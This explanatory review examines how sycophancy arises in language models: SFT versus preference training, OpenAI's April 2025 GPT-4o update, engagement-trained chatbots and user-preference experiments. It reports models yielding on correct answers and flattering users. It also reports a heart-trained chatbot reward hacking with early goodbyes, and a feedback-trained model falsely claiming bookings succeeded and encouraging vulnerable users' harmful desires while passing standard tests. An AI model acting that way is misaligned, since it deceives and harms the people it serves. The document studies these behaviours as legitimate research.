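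The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found that DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 less likely to do so. Their estimates of the size of the change in OLMo 3 differ, mainly because the studies differ in whether the user names a different answer.

| What OLMo 3 does | After SFT | After DPO | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user only objects | 12.5% | 31.6% | Blank and colleagues |
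| Gives up a correct answer when the user names a wrong one | 97.5% | 96.7% | Blank and colleagues |
| Gives up a correct mathematical answer when the user names a wrong one | 46.9% | 53.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| Gives up a correct medical answer when the user names a wrong one | 86.7% | 82.2% | Yang and colleagues |

SycEval's simulated user always names a wrong answer. In the test by Blank and colleagues, naming a wrong answer was enough to make the SFT checkpoint give in almost every time, so DPO could hardly increase the rate. Their main result covers only challenges that name no answer, where the SFT checkpoint kept its own answer fairly consistently. A researcher who used only one type of challenge could conclude either that DPO more than doubles sycophancy or that it has no effect, depending on the type.

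The choice of questions also matters. Blank and colleagues kept only the questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, about 7% of the original set, so most were probably easy. They also required a one-letter reply. Yang and colleagues let each model write a full answer and tested it on the questions it had answered correctly. Their checkpoints were therefore tested on different questions, which may partly explain a change in score.

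### Influence and firmness

A model can also change its answer less often without becoming any harder to influence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two effects in 13 checkpoints from five model families. They define

gap = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

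The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 20%. The gap in log probability is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. After further training, the same model might give the two answers 95% and 2%. The gap is then about 3.9, and the same push is too small to change the answer. A test that only counts changed answers would show less sycophancy, although the user's words had just as much influence.

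Training after the base stage made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger. This may help explain why SycEval scores fell between the base and SFT checkpoints in all three models that Yang and colleagues tested.

Yao and colleagues also found that two behaviors often called sycophancy develop differently. The first is deference to a claim that appears in the question. Every base model already showed it, and a professor's claim swayed the models more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this effect has nothing to do with pleasing anyone, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

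The second behavior is giving up an answer after the user objects. When the user expressed doubt without naming another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model. Tülu 3 dropped its answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, dropped them more often after each stage. This behavior therefore does arise after pretraining, as the preference-training hypothesis would suggest, but SFT is enough to produce it.

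The distinction explains some of the conflict in earlier research, because Perez and colleagues put the user's view in the question, while other researchers challenged the model's answers during a conversation. It does not explain why nostalgebraist got a different result from Perez and colleagues with the same test.

### The trouble with testing base models

Base models are hard to test because they have not learned to hold a conversation. Yang and colleagues gave them plain question-and-answer text to continue, and on ELEPHANT a second model judged only 15% to 48% of the replies to be coherent and relevant. When people asked for advice, the OLMo 3 base model comforted them in 26% of all its replies, but in 47% of the coherent and relevant ones. SFT's contribution looks much smaller when only those replies are counted.

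A simpler version of the test failed to measure sycophancy in two base models. Yang and colleagues showed the models posts by people whom the Reddit forum had blamed and asked for a one-word verdict. SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of the writers and OLMo 3's cleared 99.7%, so each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, address part of this problem with a control. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines, each running from a base model to a released one. In one case, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable," and the user then disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured yielding as how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral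 remark.

At the end of its first phase of pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, and disagreement raised that rate by 24 percentage points. A test without the neutral control would have counted the 46% as sycophancy too, though it reflects instability.

That added effect rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, the next phase, in which the developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining text. OLMo 3's base model was therefore already trained on examples of an assistant answering instructions, so its scores don't show what a model learns from ordinary writing alone. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points with SFT. Across 29 of the lines, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling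 in others.

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai measured how well each checkpoint predicts which questions the released model will yield on, beyond what its responses to neutral remarks already predict. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction. For the standard version of OLMo 3, checkpoints from pretraining scored at most 0.15, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53, and the DPO checkpoint scored 0.92. Preference training may therefore change which questions a model yields on while barely changing how often it yields on average.

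Huang and Cai write the first verdict themselves, so a model that abandons it may be correcting a mistake. Their study is good evidence about when models learn to yield to users, but it cannot distinguish harmful yielding from justified changes of verdict.

### Flattery learned from other models

Flattery that appears after SFT could still result from raters' approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models wrote a sizable share of the SFT examples in these open recipes, and those models had already gone through preference training. If raters' approval made the commercial models sycophantic, the open models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Preference training would then be the original cause, even though the sycophancy appeared before the open model's own preference stage.

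Blank and colleagues have some evidence that a model can become more sycophantic by imitating example answers. They trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint further on the preferred answers alone. The model then gave in to challenges 21.3% of the time, up from 12.5%, although the data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user. They did not repeat this with answers from a model that gives in less often, so the extra fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the increase.

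Base models can learn flattery too, because recent web text includes a lot of chatbot writing. But the base models in Anthropic's and Google's early results predate ChatGPT, so they must have learned to agree from something else, most likely human conversation.

A direct test would train one model on SFT examples written only by people and another on examples written by chatbots, and compare them before any preference training. Yang and colleagues only made a preliminary check with a public collection of human preferences. For all three models, this collection scored lower on their internal measure of sycophancy than either the SFT data or the preference data. This fits the idea that chatbot writing is more sycophantic than human writing, but the result depends on the same measure that gave a high score to the text about Mr. Johnson's trip to the pool.

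SFT can also encourage flattery through tone. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training language models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy." A developer can teach warmth with example answers alone, so kind and encouraging examples might make a chatbot more sycophantic even if they are all accurate.

### Preferences without people

None of the three open recipes tests the effect of human approval, because models supplied the preferences. OLMo 3's developers either assumed the larger Qwen model's answer was better or used GPT-4.1 as the judge. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs. SmolLM3's developers drew on Tülu 3's preference data.

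This limits what we can conclude from the results of Yang and colleagues, who suggest that human preferences may be less to blame for sycophancy than developers' decisions about training data. Their experiment shows that the preference stage added little in these models, but it cannot show what would have happened if people had done the rating. The best evidence on that question is still the work of Sharma's team on human raters and Claude 2. Developers are also responsible for both stages, since they choose the preference pairs as well as the SFT examples.

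Model-made preferences pose a different problem for the hypothesis that preference training causes sycophancy by rewarding approval. Sycophancy rose with the Qwen pairs even though no person had approved the preferred responses. DPO can pass on a habit that no rater rewarded, so a rise in sycophancy during the preference stage is not by itself evidence that people like flattery.

### What survives of the hypothesis

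In these open models, the SFT checkpoint was already about as sycophantic as the finished model on most measures, so sycophancy did not arise mainly during RLHF or DPO. There is still good evidence that preference training can substantially raise or lower particular kinds of sycophancy, and that it strongly affects which questions a model will yield on. Some of the flattery that appears after SFT may also have originally come from approval, but nobody has yet measured how much.

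Commercial motives could also contribute to flattery that appears before preference training. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot can choose warm, agreeable SFT examples, just as it can choose raters who like agreement.

Commercial chatbots may also behave differently from the models in these studies. Most of the detailed results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, although Yao and colleagues, and Huang and Cai, included some with about 70 billion. Differences in training probably matter more than size. Commercial developers can collect far more human judgements, optimize harder and repeat the process with each release. They can also train on their own users' reactions, which the preference data in these open recipes do not include.

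## What happens when users' own reactions become the training signal?

When a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks or return visits, its customers become the raters. The chatbot is then rewarded for something the company also wants for business reasons, so a commercial goal can shape its behavior directly. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, and experiments at other companies show how these signals change a chatbot's behavior.

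### The version called HH

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company trained and tested the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that describes how the company chose the update.

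Engineers created many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to separate groups of users and compare how the groups respond. One version, called HH inside the company, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH did less well with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

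Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

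The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most extreme flattery but left a sycophantic model as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

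OpenAI made two separate decisions here. It chose the signals that trained HH, and it later chose to release HH despite the team's doubts.

### What OpenAI trained the model on

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

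A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two scores:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

In the earlier example, a user believes that muscle can turn into fat. Suppose the primary score favors the correction by 0.5 and the thumbs score favors agreement by 1. Agreement's lead in the total reward is then 1.5w − 0.5, which is negative when w is small and positive when w is above one third. If the model agrees 30% of the time before training and the strength of optimization is β = 4, the results are:

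| Weight on thumbs (w) | Agreement's lead in the reward | Agreement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 54% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that flattery can return if a developer gives less weight to the score that discourages it, even if the score itself stays the same.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that examined HH reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the explanation but is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same internal inquiry.

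OpenAI was also already using user feedback before April 2025. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the fuller account calls the thumbs reward an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, such as to select examples, but neither statement explains the difference.

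A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI relied on users' choices for much longer. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on these choices, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The model did so well with users that engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

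If this report is right, it helps explain why GG also flattered users. Going back to GG would have removed the thumbs reward added in April but not the effects of earlier training based on users' choices.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave a different explanation, The Decoder reported. He said that when ChatGPT's memory feature was new, the plan was to let people see the profiles the chatbot had made of them. In his account, they reacted so badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the developers hid the profiles and trained the model to flatter. The flattery would then be deliberate rather than a side effect. But Parakhin worked for Microsoft, not OpenAI, and OpenAI says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, so his explanation has weaker support than the one based on user feedback.

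### Why OpenAI released it

The training signals explain how HH came to flatter users, but not why OpenAI released it to everyone. OpenAI says that test results were good but its expert testers had doubts, and that it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests looked at "usage patterns" as well as thumbs clicks and side-by-side preferences. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. The company had been tracking usage since early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement firm to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that the tracking was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

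ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI made these choices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff in December 2025 to delay work on advertising, which was still unfinished. Even without advertisers, OpenAI was using the kind of engagement metric that critics associate with advertising.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable use of the metric, but people may also return to a chatbot because it tells them they are brilliant, and the return rate counts those visits too.

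Choosing among finished models by their return rates is also optimization, similar to best-of-N selection but applied to whole models instead of single answers. If flattery brings people back, this selection will favor the more flattering candidates, and removing the thumbs reward would not have fixed that. It is unclear how much this mattered in April, because neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the size of HH's advantage in return rates or says how sycophantic the other candidates were.

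The two accounts also differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning rather than a vague feeling that something was off.

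A test for sycophancy could have settled the disagreement before launch, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The omission is good evidence that the process was weak, but it does little to show that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot, because a company that cared only about accuracy could also have left the test out.

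### Can a chatbot learn to bring people back?

An early experiment shows that training reward models on users' behavior can raise retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested this on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained small reward models on records of what users had done after each message. The chatbot, which received no further training, wrote four possible replies, and the reward model selected which one to send.

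The researchers compared three reward models with a version that had none, assigning a separate group of new users to each and following them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
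| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the version without a reward model, and each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. The gains are large for a method that only chose among four replies from a 6-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A company can therefore pursue time spent without pursuing return visits, or the reverse.

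Irvine and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so the chosen replies may have been more flattering, but they may also have been funnier or more coherent. The results also suggest that approval and engagement do not always rise together. Users could rate messages from one to four stars, and 84% of the rated messages got four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. One that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more for engagement than earning the highest rating.

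### Training on hearts

Meta later tested a signal closer to the one in the April update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to messages. Unlike the Chai team, they used the signal to train the chatbot itself.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. Among new users, a first-day share of heart reactions that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up clicks. These are correlations, and people who gave more hearts may have liked the product more from the start. But the choice shows how a commercial goal can become a training signal, because the researchers preferred a measure of satisfaction that was correlated with users coming back.

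Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
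| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Training the chatbot to get more hearts made it more cheerful with everyone and increased its use of exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on hearts did little to encourage accuracy.

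The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often react to a friendly farewell with a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye early, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers had picked this signal partly for its link with retention, but training on it led the chatbot to end conversations. Even when a commercial goal influences the choice of signal, the trained behavior may not serve that goal.

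The experiment shows that training a chatbot on user approval can make it warmer and less helpful. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot agreed with false beliefs or unfairly took the user's side.

Another Meta team made engagement its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the team compared eight new versions with existing ones in week-long A/B tests, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

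Most of the reward came from trained annotators, whom Meta asked to rank responses by how engaging they were. A company's commercial goals can therefore influence a chatbot through paid raters, if the company tells them what to look for. This makes it harder to separate the two hypotheses by looking at who did the rating.

Nie and colleagues also considered using thumbs-up clicks as a direct reward but decided against it. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and the team compared the resulting bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The team still used predicted clicks to help select examples for SFT. Users' approval can therefore influence a commercial chatbot before preference training begins, which the open training recipes could not show.

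A reward model scored one version's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet active users engaged 2.9% less. Training had raised the reward model's scores at the expense of the user preferences they were meant to predict. The team then capped that rate at 65%, and engagement rose again in later versions. A company that wants engagement therefore has a commercial reason to prevent the crudest reward hacking, but not necessarily to prevent flattery that users enjoy. This study, like the other two, did not measure sycophancy.

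### When only a few users reward flattery

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked directly for harmful behavior. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with earlier safety training, on reactions from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. The training method was KTO, which is related to DPO but learns from responses individually labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and trained again.

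They built four situations in which a user might reward a bad response:

- **Therapy:** a user wants support for a harmful desire, such as a return to drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking:** a travel tool fails, but the user cannot see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely.
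- **Politics:** a user's question reveals a political opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The model had behaved well in most of these situations before training, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. As few as 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded good advice.

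The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the vulnerable users' harmful desires while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible, so the model could use other clues. Paid raters usually reveal little about themselves to the model they are judging, while a user who writes the prompt and then rates the answer reveals much more. This is another reason to worry about the author-coupled rating that Shapira and colleagues describe.

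Standard tests often failed to detect the change. On the sycophancy tests from Sharma's team, many harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some situations. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

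These findings expose a weakness in A/B tests that compare averages. An update that harms two users in a hundred and pleases the rest can still raise the average rating. If the two harmed users also enjoy the flattery, the problem will not show up even in their own ratings.

The experiment is strong evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority. It does not show how large that minority is among real users, because the researchers simulated the users and decided what they would reward. Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are also small and old compared with current chatbots. HH's failure was different because it flattered people so openly that they noticed within hours, and an ordinary sycophancy test would probably have caught it.

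### A training mistake or a growth goal?

On one reading, OpenAI made a technical mistake in April 2025. It added a training signal that seemed reasonable, did not realize how strongly the signal favored agreement, and had no test that would have revealed the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, similarly treats the episode as a predictable result of training for short-term approval. This reading fits OpenAI's account and the research on raters, and it does not assume a commercial motive.

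OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though it had done better than the alternatives at bringing users back. This also suggests that the company cared about more than return visits. But public ridicule can drive users away, so the withdrawal does not rule out a concern for growth.

The other reading is that OpenAI's pursuit of growth shaped its training and release decisions. The company tracked how often users returned, judged updates by that measure and chose the version that did best on it over the objections of its own specialists. According to the report about LUPO, early versions of GPT-4o that had learned heavily from users' choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Their main advantage was that people liked them, and engineers continued with the method for that reason.

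*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users saw ChatGPT's flattery as a deliberate decision to keep them engaged. Their suspicion is understandable, but it is weak evidence about the company's motives because they could not see its decisions.

The evidence that OpenAI was pursuing growth is stronger for the release than for the training. Return rates were among the results in HH's favor, and OpenAI admits that positive signals from users outweighed its testers' doubts. There is good evidence that OpenAI used user approval as a training signal, but less evidence about why. A company may train on approval to gain users or because it believes approval shows that an answer was helpful, and the same team can have both motives. A biased signal can therefore be the technical cause of the flattery, while a growth goal explains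 why the company used that signal and trusted it over its own staff.

If growth played a part, it did so without advertising revenue, although OpenAI may have expected to sell ads one day. The public evidence does not show how much that prospect mattered in April 2025 compared with subscriptions and investor confidence, but internal records might. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

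## Do users want flattery, and would any seller supply it?

OpenAI released HH partly because the people who tried it liked it. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a company has a reason to build one even without advertisers. A subscriber who enjoys being told they are right may renew for the same reason that a free user returns and sees another ad. The argument that flattery sells under every revenue model therefore requires both that users prefer flattery and that sellers respond to this preference. Experiments partly support the first claim, while the case for the second is mostly economic theory.

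### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. Another language model sorted the replies, and the approval rate is the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

| Prompts | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
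|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The 87% is not stated in the study but calculated from it, by adding the human rate of 39% to the 48-point gap given in the main text. The study's summary says that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is also a gap in percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would put the models' rate at about 58% (39% × 1.49). The study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and it does the same for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero and a relative increase would have no meaning. The Decoder gives the labels for the advice questions as 38 to 55 percentage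 points. Models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did.

The human rate is based on advice from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the study), and both groups may be blunter than a friend would be. The 87% also leaves out replies that neither explicitly approved nor disapproved. These were the majority, since a typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

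### Do people prefer the chatbot that takes their side?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The forum had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to side with the participant or to challenge them.

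The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers compared with the other version. The last two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, 804 people | Imagined dilemma, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
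| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to apologize. They also trusted it more and rated its competence and integrity higher. The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on whether people would return, so approval seems to have attracted them more than friendliness did.

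Many participants did not recognize the flattery. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and Stanford (2026) reports that participants rated the two versions as equally objective. A user who mistakes approval for an impartial judgement has no reason to look for a more critical product.

These results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiments had no neutral version, because when the researchers tried one, people often took it as approval. Participants also only stated an intention to return, and none had to choose between products or pay for one.

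A later experiment included a neutral option. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to report that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to report that it had given the most useful advice. Still, 45.4% picked one of the other two, so a company that sold a less flattering chatbot would have customers.

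Hall and Hart (2026) compared a default chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions, with one that validated users' views and one that challenged them. In the experiment, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of the three. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

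*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for everyday tasks. Participants rated an "objective" version of a chatbot 3.66 for respect on average, and a strongly sycophantic version 4.47. The default version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the mildly or strongly sycophantic versions. In both experiments, users liked the default about as much as a chatbot instructed to flatter them.

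### Do users want more than they already get?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether users would prefer a chatbot more sycophantic than those already on the market. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. For each task, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each participant experienced all three conditions over the ten tasks.

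The researchers designed the baseline to resemble ChatGPT. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The other chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, and 77% of the arguments it raised supported their leaning.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

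| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model, GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful, enjoyed it less and wanted it less, but all three effects were tiny and the last was only marginally significant. The experiment is good evidence that extra flattery did not attract these users, but it does not show that they strongly disliked it. The newer model's advantage was much larger, so in this setting a company would have gained more from improving its model than from changing how much the model flattered users.

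The chats also affected people's decisions. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the benefit of the advice, leaving the gap about the same as when people decided alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

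Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the *Science* study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so it did not measure how either affects people compared with having no chatbot. Their objection concerns the size of the harm and does not undermine the finding that people preferred the chatbot that took their side.

### A preference that levels off

The experiments seem to disagree about whether users like flattery, but they compared different amounts of it.

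| Experiment | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Users' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's behavior | Approves about as often as commercial chatbots | Clearly preferred more |
| Hall and Hart | Challenges the user | Default chatbot | Clearly preferred more |
| Hall and Hart | Default chatbot | Validates the user | Little difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Resembles ChatGPT | Supports the user's leaning more often | Slightly preferred less |

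The simplest reading is that users become more satisfied as a chatbot moves from criticizing them to agreeing as much as current products do, and that further agreement leaves their satisfaction flat or slightly lower. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. If so, competition for users would keep sycophancy roughly where it is. That would fit both their conclusion that the market is not pushing sycophancy higher and the view of Cheng and colleagues that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce it.

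The subject of the conversation could also explain part of the difference. Many of the economic tasks paid a bonus for a good decision, so misleading encouragement could cost participants money, whereas people who felt justified in a quarrel lost no bonus for it. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which tasks they wanted a chatbot's help with, they chose complex tasks and tasks with correct answers more often, and moral tasks less often. Hall and Hart's result suggests that the preference levels off for relationship problems too, if their validating chatbot did flatter more than the default.

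HH does not fit this pattern neatly, because users in OpenAI's tests preferred it even though it flattered more than its makers thought acceptable. But HH may also have differed from the other versions in ways that users had good reason to like. An average can also hide users who want far more validation than most. These experiments lasted minutes, so they cannot show what people want from a chatbot after months of use.

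### Are companies competing to flatter?

If more flattery always won more customers, companies would have a reason to keep adding it. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend toward more flattery by testing 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each of the 30 tasks, and had a version of Claude count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

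On average, every model raised more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 74% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. The earliest models leaned toward the user somewhat less than later ones. But since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

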